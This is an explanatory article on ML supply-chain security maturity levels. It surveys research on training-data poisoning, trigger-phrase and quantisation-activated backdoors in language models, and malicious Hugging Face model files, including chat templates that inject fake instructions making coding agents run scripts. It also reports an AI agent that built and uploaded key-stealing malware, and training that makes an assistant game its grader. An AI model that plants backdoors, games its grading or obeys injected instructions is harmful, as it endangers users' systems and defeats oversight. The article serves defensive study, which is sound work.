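# Maturity levels for securing the machine-learning supply chain

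## What is a machine-learning supply chain, and what does a maturity level grade?

A machine-learning supply chain consists of the data, models, software and computing equipment that go into a machine-learning system, together with the people and firms who supply them. Few teams make all of it themselves. Teams commonly take a model that another organisation has trained, train it a little further on data from somewhere else, and run the result with free software that volunteers maintain. Any of these parts can arrive in a state its maker did not intend. Several bodies have therefore published scales that rate how well a model, a pipeline or an organisation is protected against tampering. Each step on such a scale is a maturity level, which adds requirements to the level below it. Ordinary software has its own scales, and the main public one is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts).

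The schemes use the same terms for different things. "Level 2" may be a fact about one file in one scheme and a judgement about a whole company in another, and a buyer who confuses the two can believe they have an assurance that nobody gave.

An ML artifact is any file or collection of files that a machine-learning pipeline takes in or produces, such as a dataset, a configuration file, a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces the model can process). The producer makes and releases an artifact, and the consumer takes it in. One firm is often both. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who build applications on them, and 60% of the publishers gave "model integrator" as one of their roles.

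### From raw data to a deployed application

There is no agreed way to divide the supply chain into parts. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) divides it into library, dataset, model and application. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) does not list the library separately and adds infrastructure. It is easier to follow one model through time and ask who is in control at each step.

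The supply chain begins with data collection. A developer gathers text or images from the web, buys them, or pays contractors to label them, and then removes duplicates and filters out what looks useless. Control is already divided at this stage, because website owners decide what their pages contain, labelling contractors decide what the labels are, and the developer decides what to keep. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 2026) uses the term "grey zones" for places where control and accountability are fragmented or unclear, and lists outsourced data collection and labelling among them. The developer also sets the mixture, meaning how heavily each source counts. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. These percentages may be stored in a small configuration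 file, and changing them changes the model.

In training, a program adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. Large companies and laboratories usually run this step because they can pay for the computing power. But the program depends on frameworks that others maintain, such as PyTorch, and the machines may belong to a cloud provider. Long runs also save checkpoints (copies of the partly trained weights), so whoever administers the storage has some control too.

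Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a particular task. The organisation that fine-tunes a model is often not the one that first trained it. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that different teams typically handle initial training, fine-tuning and deployment, and that the model sits in separate storage between these stages.

The next step is quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on smaller machines. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The laboratory that trained the model may quantise it, but often somebody else does. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses the download history of Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site that stores and distributes models), and describes a new layer of intermediaries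 who repackage and quantise other people's models. Three such groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. A person who downloads a well-known model may therefore receive a file that the original laboratory never handled.

A model hub's operator controls the storage and the accounts, while each uploader controls the files and most of the description. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to draw family trees. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. That model has eighteen direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantisations. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants, which extend the tree to five generations. The links in such a tree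 come from a tag that names a model's parent, so a model whose uploader leaves the tag blank has no visible parent. The same kind of metadata can name the licence and the training datasets, and *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) uses it to connect 12,180 code repositories with 3,988 models and 708 datasets.

Finally, a developer builds the model into an application with a user interface, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps a store of documents that can be retrieved for the model. Some developers never hold the weights because they send requests to a model that another company runs. They choose their supplier but have very little control over the earlier stages of the supply chain.

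People at the end of the chain don't seem to see very far back. In a survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of consumers had traced a model beyond its immediate parent. To verify a base model, 60% of producers and 40% of consumers looked at the hub's tags and description pages, whereas 24% of producers and 14.7% of consumers audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. The researchers sent about 2,500 invitations and got 145 answers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and people who answer such a survey may well be more careful than most. Sometimes the information isn't available. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and only 39% in 2025.

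### An example firm

The rest of the discussion uses the example of a firm that downloads an open model from a hub. The firm uses open-source libraries to fine-tune the model on a dataset it has bought, then quantises the result to 4 bits and publishes it on the hub.

| Part of the work | Who controls it |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | The producer who trained and uploaded it; the hub operator, who stores it |
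| Fine-tuning dataset | The seller, and whoever collected and labelled the data for the seller |
| Libraries | Their maintainers, and the maintainers of the packages those libraries need |
| Fine-tuning run | The firm, on its own machines or a cloud provider's |
| Quantisation | The firm, with somebody else's tool |
| Published model | The firm, which writes the description; the hub operator, who distributes the files |

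The firm starts as a consumer and becomes a producer when it releases its 4-bit model. Anyone who downloads that model is a consumer, as the firm was, but the firm is now an additional organisation in their supply chain.

### Five kinds of record

Every scheme of levels relies on some of the same records, and people often confuse them.

A **digest** is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single byte of the file changes the digest. If the digest of the weights the firm downloaded matches the one on the model's page, the firm knows that its copy matches the file somebody used to compute the published digest, but not who that person was.

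A **signature** links a digest to its signer. The signer uses a secret key to sign the digest, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A model usually consists of many files, so in the format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), one signature covers a list of all the files and their digests. If one byte of the tokenizer changes, its digest no longer matches the list and the check fails. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signature goes into a separate file, which can be stored beside the model, so signing doesn't change the weights. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog this way. Its guide, *Model Signature Verification*, treats the signature check as separate from the automatic comparison of checksums (in effect, digests) that its software runs on downloaded files.

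An **attestation** is a signed statement about an artifact. For instance, a testing company might sign the sentence "the model with this digest answered 82% of the questions in this test correctly". A reader can verify that the company made the statement and that nobody has edited it since, but has to trust the company that the score is accurate.

**Provenance** is the record of who made an artifact, from what inputs and by what process. For the firm's published model, it would include the digests of the base model and dataset, the versions of the libraries and training script, the settings of the run, and the quantisation step. For training data, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording each source with its exact version, point of origin, digests, contents and size, and every transformation of the data. Provenance is important for models because fine-tuning and quantisation change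 the weights. The firm's 4-bit file has a different digest from the base model, so the original producer's signature cannot be used to verify it, and only provenance connects the two files.

A **bill of materials** is a list of components. The *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, defines it as a "nested inventory", since each component may have components of its own. The firm's bill would list the base model, dataset, tokenizer and libraries, and under each library the packages it needs.

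The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has proposed a voluntary minimum list of entries for an AI bill of materials, grouped into seven clusters. The entries for a model include its producer, digest, licence, and a description that covers the earlier model it descends from, so the bill also carries some provenance. The bill's author need not be the model's producer, and the list has a separate entry for each. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the group accepts that a bill of materials is "not sufficient" by itself. Somebody still has to compare the components with lists of known flaws and act on the result.

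### Where maturity levels come from

Maturity levels for software began in the 1980s, when the US Air Force turned to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University for a way to choose contractors that could be relied on to write software. *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) set out five levels. At the first, *initial*, work is ad hoc. At the second, *repeatable*, managers control costs, schedules and changes well enough to repeat earlier successes on similar jobs. At the third, *defined*, the process has a written structure that people follow even in a crisis. At the fourth, *managed*, the process also produces measurements. At the fifth, *optimized*, the organisation uses those measurements to improve the process.

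The order of the levels is part of the theory. Humphrey argued that measuring a process is confusing until the process is defined, and that each level should be within reasonable reach of the one before. Preliminary tests covered about 35 projects in ten organisations.

In September of that year, *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) set out the scoring method, which used a questionnaire with yes-or-no answers. To reach level 2, a contractor had to answer "yes" to at least 80% of the level 2 questions and at least 90% of a subset marked with an asterisk. If there were 40 questions, 10 of them with asterisks, the contractor would need at least 32 "yes" answers overall, including at least 9 of the 10. For level 3, the assessors pooled the questions for levels 2 and 3 and applied the same two thresholds, and they continued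 this way for higher levels. Two contractors could therefore hold the same level while lacking different practices. According to a footnote, the thresholds were "arbitrarily established" for consistency.

The institute later developed this framework into the Capability Maturity Model, which many other fields have imitated. Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues state the framework's premise, that the quality of a software product comes largely from the quality of the process used to make it. The questionnaire therefore covers how the contractor works, and the level is a prediction about software the contractor has yet to write. A buyer can reasonably want such a prediction before signing a contract, but it is different from an inspection of a program.

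### Four things a level can grade

The schemes that came later did not all keep to organisations. A level may grade any of four objects.

The narrowest thing a maturity level can grade is a single artifact. The level applies only to files with specific digests, so it covers exact copies but lapses as soon as anyone changes the files. The firm's 4-bit version would therefore have to qualify for its own level, whatever level the base model had.

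A level can also grade the process that built an artifact. The assessor asks how the training run worked, who could interfere with it, and whether it left a trustworthy record. The process can earn a high level even when its inputs are poor. For example, the firm could fine-tune on a bad dataset, but do so on well-protected machines and keep a complete log that accurately identifies the dataset.

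Some schemes grade a finished system, meaning the model together with its filters, libraries, document store and interface. The whole system is closest to what a user interacts with, but it also changes most often, because updating any component produces a system the assessor has not seen.

The broadest thing a level can grade is an organisation, as in the 1987 method. An assessor looks at the firm's practices, such as whether it vets its suppliers and whether anyone is responsible for doing so. The organisation's level covers products that don't exist yet, but a buyer can infer little from it about any one product. In 1987, assessors averaged the levels of several projects to get the contractor's level. A contractor with projects at levels 2, 3 and 4 would be graded 3, but the buyer might get the team at level 2.

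A high grade for one of these objects doesn't imply a high grade for the others. The firm could sign its published files properly but keep no record of how it made them, or have a good written policy on suppliers but leave this release unsigned.

### Evidence and questionnaires

Levels also differ in how someone can confirm that they have been met. Some rest on evidence that a consumer can check. For example, anyone with the model, its signature and the right public key can verify the signature without asking the producer, and will get the same result.

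Others are based on answers to questions. Rose-Hulman's *Software Process Maturity Questionnaire* (2005), a classroom adaptation of a 1994 survey from the Software Engineering Institute, tells respondents to record "yes" only if a practice is well established and consistently performed. If people skip it under difficult circumstances, the answer is "no". The rule is sensible, but applying it takes an honest and well-informed person. Humphrey, writing about managers who use process data to judge their staff, warned that few people can be counted on for reliable data about their own performance. He preferred to test an organisation at the lowest level by watching what it did in a crisis.

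Questionnaire answers can be checked, though. Under the 1987 method, a trained team visited each contractor, normally for at least three working days. The team made a preliminary estimate of the level, then asked for documents and demonstrations to support the "yes" answers on which that estimate depended. The result still involved judgement, but this outside check made the answers credible. A firm that fills in the same form alone and announces its level skips that check.

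Checkable evidence also has limits. Anyone can verify a signature, but it doesn't show whether the firm vets its suppliers. The best way to find that out may be to ask the firm and then check. How far a signed provenance record can be trusted also depends on who wrote it. If an employee of the firm writes the record by hand and signs it, a consumer can confirm who signed it but must take the contents on trust, as with a questionnaire. A record that a separate build service generates during the run is harder for that employee to falsify.

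## How can training data and pretrained models be poisoned?

A model's weights can be free of malicious code and still be dangerous, because they determine what the model does. An attacker can alter the weights directly or through the training data. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker often wants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

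*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose someone trains a small model to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, an attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user. If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the trained model answers Lima, but if the same question starts with "Quartz ledger:", it answers Quito. When a backdoor works well, the attack success rate (the share of triggered prompts that produce the bad behaviour) is close to 100%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stays the same, so a tester who doesn't know the phrase would have to guess it to find the backdoor.

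### Getting examples into a training set

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already edit the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could poison one.

Large image datasets are often only lists of web addresses with captions, since the images take up too much space or raise copyright problems. Each user of the list downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. By then some domain names have expired, and anybody can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60. A much smaller share can be enough to poison a model. When researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset, or 0.00025% of it, a model trained on that copy misclassified the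 picture they had targeted in 60% of cases.

Attackers can also poison training data by editing sites that anyone can edit. Developers who train on Wikipedia use its official snapshots, which the site produces on a published schedule and in a predictable order. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the snapshot reaches that article stays in the snapshot permanently.

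A digest would expose the swapped images if the maintainer had published one for each image when compiling the list. It would not expose the Wikipedia edit, because the snapshot contains that edit from the start. The snapshot's digest would match, and any signature on it would be valid. Such checks compare data with its source, so they miss changes made before publication (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). Provenance would be more useful here. If the snapshot recorded the time of each revision, a developer could leave out very recent edits and those that volunteers later reverted.

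Digests also have practical problems. Only two of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied had cryptographic digests of the images, and almost none of the download tools for those two checked them. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added checks after the researchers contacted them. But images also change for innocent reasons, such as resizing, and a digest can't distinguish these changes from an attack. By April 2022, a strict check would have rejected about 175 million of the images in LAION-400M because they no longer matched the originals.

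Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison training data and found none. But the Australian guidance, which agencies from seven other countries co-sealed, reports that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, though it doesn't describe a specific case.

### How many documents does an attacker need?

Large models would be fairly safe from poisoning if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of their training data, because they train on so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need to do this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each size trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The two smallest sizes also had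 runs with half and twice as many tokens per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and ran every combination of model size, token count and number of poisoned documents three times.

Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

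The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights but only 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. An earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

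Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The figure of 250 applies to one very simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

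If the poisoned documents were on the web when the developer collected the data, the dataset's digest and signature would still be valid. A list of sources wouldn't identify 250 poisoned documents among millions either. But if somebody later identified the attacker's website, provenance records would show which datasets included it and which models were trained on them.

### Data that is harmless until someone mixes it

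The example firm has bought a dataset for fine-tuning. To check it, the firm might fine-tune a spare copy of the model on it, test the result, and approve the dataset if nothing looks wrong. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can miss a backdoor that appears once the firm adds its own clean data.

Researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 examples with no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and to none that didn't. Longer training on the poisoned lists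 alone didn't have this effect.

The same thing happened with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples in which the assistant games its grading criterion, under a system prompt that asks it only to pass the grading script. When all 970 training examples were of this type, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples were of this type and the rest were normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%.

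Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can attribute the German influence to either, and it is easier to attribute it to the task. Ordinary chat doesn't involve number lists, so no German appears. Clean examples show the same task without the influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model expresses this as

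$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where *L* is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is the similarity of the two tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to about 76%. The formula doesn't cover everything, since a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without clean data.

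This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data hardly matters, because they never trained on poisoned examples alone.

The experiments used small models and purpose-built data, so it is unclear how often this would happen by accident or how well it would work on a large model. The effect also depends on what the buyer adds, since the German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. Still, the results mean that nobody can certify a dataset as harmless for every use. The firm has to test the model trained on the full mixture, and even then it will find the backdoor only if it happens to try the name Michael.

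Both the bought dataset and the firm's own would have valid digests and signatures. A provenance record could expose the problem if it included the instructions given to the model that wrote the examples, but a dishonest seller would leave them out.

### Backdoors that pass to fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning adjusts existing weights, so a backdoor in a pretrained model may remain in models that others build from it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this with road signs in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a classifier of US signs to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when a particular sticker, the trigger, was present. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. They then retrained a backdoored US classifier to recognise Swedish signs, as an innocent user might, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

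Language models have the same weakness, although fine-tuning weakens ordinary backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has no influence after releasing the model. The user first fine-tunes it on clean examples of the task that the backdoor targets, then on unrelated tasks. Several rounds of this fine-tuning made existing backdoors 50% to 70% less effective. The paper also presents a backdoor that clean training tends to reinforce, which kept over 99% of its effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

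Backdoors in pretrained robot-control models can also survive fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports one that still succeeded 79.8% of the time on real-world tasks after clean fine-tuning, compared with 36.6% for an earlier attack. Fine-tuning on trusted data is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who expects it. Accuracy tests don't help much to detect backdoors either. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a language model fine-tuned on an unrelated task kept a backdoor that worked about 40% of the time, but its accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, close to the 91.68% of a model fine-tuned from a clean one.

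Whether the records help depends on when the attack happened. Gu and colleagues found that people often downloaded pretrained models in ways that would let someone substitute a different file. The producer's signed digest would expose such a substitution, but neither the digest nor provenance would expose a backdoor that the producer added or that came from poisoned data without the producer's knowledge. If somebody discovers a backdoor a year after release, provenance records make it possible to find and warn the people who fine-tuned the model, though this would miss models with a blank parent tag on the hub.

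### Weights that misbehave only after quantisation

Quantisation rounds every weight to one of a small set of values. If the allowed values were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then 0.28 and 0.33 would both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same quantised model, so an attacker can publish a full-precision model that behaves well until it is quantised. Quantisation alone triggers the bad behaviour, without the user typing anything special.

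*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that this works on GGUF, a family of formats popular for running models on personal computers. The table gives the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B with one of the 4-bit formats.

| Behaviour | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code completions with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
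| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

On the code test, the attacked model looks safer than the original until somebody quantises it. That person may well be innocent, like the volunteers who repackage popular models on Hugging Face. In this scenario they quantise the published weights directly, whereas the example firm fine-tunes the model first. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and these results don't show how well the attack would survive that.

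In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) use the term "validation–deployment gap" for the problem that people test one version of a model and use another. The translation models they attacked never confused friendly and hostile forces at full precision, but swapped them in up to 85% of cases after quantisation. The attack carried over to some quantisation methods better than others, so a good result in one compressed format is weak evidence that another is safe.

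Some attacks don't need a second file, because many programs quantise weights while loading them. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) loaded identical files at 16 bits and at 4 bits into a system that can operate other software. The 16-bit version behaved properly, while the 4-bit version carried out the attacker's chosen action in every test. The digest was the same for both because the files were identical. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a variant in which the attacker supplies only an adapter, a small add-on file, and leaves the base model unchanged, so the base model's signature remains valid.

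A provenance record wouldn't reveal the attack, but a consumer could see from it that the 4-bit file is a different artifact from the one somebody tested. For the same reason, an attestation of a test result needs to state the precision and quantisation method used in the test. One partial defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantising. Egashira and colleagues found that this could bring code security back to its original level, but the right amount of noise varied between models, and too much made the model worse.

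### Can a buyer always find a backdoor?

Testing won't reveal a backdoor if the tester can't guess the trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases, finding the backdoor by inspecting the model's weights is also impossible in practice. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the company's model from an honestly trained one.

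Their first proof covers any classifier, but assumes that the bank can only submit inputs and see the outputs, not examine the weights. The backdoored model contains a hidden check for a valid digital signature within the input. If the signature scheme is secure, only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the bank can't find any input on which the model differs from an honestly trained version.

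A stronger result applies even when the bank can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof covers only two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, and doesn't extend to large language models. Both designs start from random numbers. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but chooses starting numbers that look random and contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard. These are certain lattice problems for random Fourier features and the planted clique problem for single-hidden-layer networks, which involves finding a hidden, fully connected group of nodes in a random graph.

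A later result favours the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only by choosing which training inputs are labelled with the bad response. The model has to learn the trigger rule from these examples, and a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it too. In experiments on four language models, attackers installed a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and obtaining them is often the hardest part.

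The trainer is a more serious threat than an outsider who can only add data, because the trainer also controls the randomness and the weights. Digests and signatures don't protect against a dishonest trainer, who would sign the backdoored model. In the stronger result of Goldwasser and colleagues, a provenance record could list the correct algorithm, data and even random numbers without revealing the backdoor. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself, or have several independent servers generate them, and then require proof that the company had used them. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. The approach also works only if the bank already knows exactly which algorithm it wants, and a bank that hires a company for its expertise usually doesn't know this.

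## How do model files and software dependencies deliver malicious code?

Some attackers use a model's files, or the libraries it depends on, to run their own program on the victim's computer, rather than poisoning data to change what the model does. That program can steal any passwords and keys stored there, and the attacker needs to know almost nothing about machine learning.

Such an attack exploits a weakness in at least one of five links: identity (who may publish or change something), review (who checks a change), build (how source code becomes a release), storage (where the files sit until someone downloads them) and loading (what the consumer's computer does when it opens them).

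### Why opening a model can run a program

Python programs often save data with a module called pickle, which for years was the usual way to save a PyTorch model. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Rebuilding many objects requires importing and calling a function, but pickle by itself doesn't limit which function the file can name. An attacker can add an instruction that passes a command to the operating system. The victim's computer runs the command while loading the model, and the model may still work normally afterward.

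Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes malicious PyTorch files on Hugging Face that used this method to download and start a remote access trojan, which lets someone else control the computer. Scanners search pickle files for suspicious instructions but can miss some. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that attackers have uploaded deliberately broken pickle files that security software could not analyse correctly. A broken file can still do harm because Python runs the instructions in order, so a command near the start runs before Python reaches the damaged part.

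The safetensors format removes this problem from the weights. A safetensors file contains a header listing the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of numbers), followed by the numbers themselves, with no instructions to execute. The loader also rejects any file that the listed tensors don't fill exactly (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*), so an attacker can't append a program to the end. Pickle files have become less dangerous too, because PyTorch 2.6 and later load them by default in a restricted mode that blocks most function calls.

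A model download usually contains more than weights. If a model has an unusual design, the standard library may lack the code to run it, so the producer can supply Python files and name them in the configuration file. The `transformers` library, which many people use to load models, runs these files only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Some models don't work without that option, and users get into the habit of switching it on. A model with safe weights can then run an attacker's program before the library reads any of the weights.

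A chat template can also deliver malicious code. The template is a small program, written in Jinja, that combines the system instructions, the user's messages and the earlier replies into the one continuous text that a language model reads. If the software runs the template without a sandbox (a restricted environment), the template may be able to access Python and then the operating system. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* warns about this risk for models in the GGUF format.

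A sandbox doesn't stop a template from adding harmful text to the conversation, because templates are designed to add text. Pillar Security described this attack on GGUF files in July 2025. The user never sees the added text in the chat window, and reading the template on the hub may not reveal it, because an attacker can make the page display a clean template.

### The AI agent that robbed itself

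In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a model on Hugging Face that combined several of these methods. A new account had published it on 24 November as "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the configuration file pointed to malicious Python code, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template tried to break out of Jinja.

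The code collected environment variables, where servers often keep passwords, along with access tokens for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A server that downloads models contacts Hugging Face anyway, so a firewall that blocks only unfamiliar addresses would let the stolen data through.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a tool for offensive security work, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent triggered the code on its own machine during a test, publishing its API key, database password and task list. JFrog doesn't know who was directing the agent.

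Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights. It had no pickle files for a scanner to flag, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The weakness was in the loading step, since Hugging Face delivered exactly what the account had uploaded and a digest of the files would have matched.

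### A program hidden in the model file

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes security research as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, all in GGUF format. They had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day.

Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k, which put a Windows remote access trojan after the last tensor in each GGUF file. The start of a GGUF file records where each tensor begins and ends, and the software that runs the model reads only those parts, so anything after the last tensor has no effect on the model and produces no warning. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, Mir2k compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises.

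The trojan couldn't start by itself. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November but didn't change their chat templates until 26 November. Anyone who checked the templates before then would have found nothing wrong. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user copied and ran that line, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

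The other three models came from the account timdedid and targeted coding agents, programs that let a language model run commands. When the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script.

The number of infections is unknown and could be much lower than the 2,428 downloads. Loading the models was not enough to infect a computer, because Mir2k needed a user to run the command and timdedid needed an agent with permission to run it. One person can also download a model several times. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to the Mir2k models and reports that copies from before 26 November contain the trojan but not the template that activates it.

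The weakness was again in loading, because the software applied a template whose output the user couldn't see. Checking digests would have protected a consumer who accepted only the version from 24 November, but not someone who first downloaded the model on 26 November, because the malicious file would have matched its digest.

Digests did help find another copy. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but a model on Ollama, another site that distributes models, had the same digest as one of the malicious files. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the Ollama model was still available and had 173 downloads.

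### How common are malicious models?

Five in 3,273,389 is about one in 650,000. The scan covered every public model repository on the site, so the figure has no sampling error. It is good evidence that very few models used these particular tricks that day, but weak evidence about malicious models in general.

Faisal reports that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF models, so most could not have contained this kind of file. Among those that could, the rate is about one in 45,000, which is still low but 14 times higher than the rate across all the repositories.

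The scan also missed everything that Hugging Face had already removed. The site had disabled the ARTEX agent's repositories two days earlier. In May 2026 it removed a fake OpenAI repository that infected Windows computers. The repository showed more than 244,000 downloads, but researchers at the security company HiddenLayer suspected that the attackers had inflated this number to push the repository up the site's trending list (PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository*).

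A count on a single day can be small even if new malicious models appear often. If they appear at a steady rate, the number online at any moment is roughly

$$N = r \times t$$

where *r* is the number that appear per day and *t* is the average number of days each one stays up. If malicious models lasted five days on average, finding five at once would suggest one new model a day, or about 365 a year. The true average is unknown, but the two Mir2k models were only two and four days old when the scan found them.

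Scanners also miss threats they aren't designed to detect. For example, Düzgün's published tool checks GGUF files for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, but neither check would reveal a backdoor trained into the weights.

A consumer's risk depends on which models they download. All five malicious models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning they would answer requests that ordinary models refuse. If the example firm takes its base model from a well-known laboratory's account, it probably runs less risk than a hobbyist who searches for uncensored models.

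### How attackers get a malicious package installed

The firm also needs libraries, which it downloads from a registry such as PyPI, the main Python registry. A single command installs a library and every package it depends on, and a package can run code during installation. The Hacker News (2026) linked the fake OpenAI repository to a server that attackers had earlier used with trevlo, a malicious package on the JavaScript registry npm. Trevlo's installation script fetched a remote access trojan.

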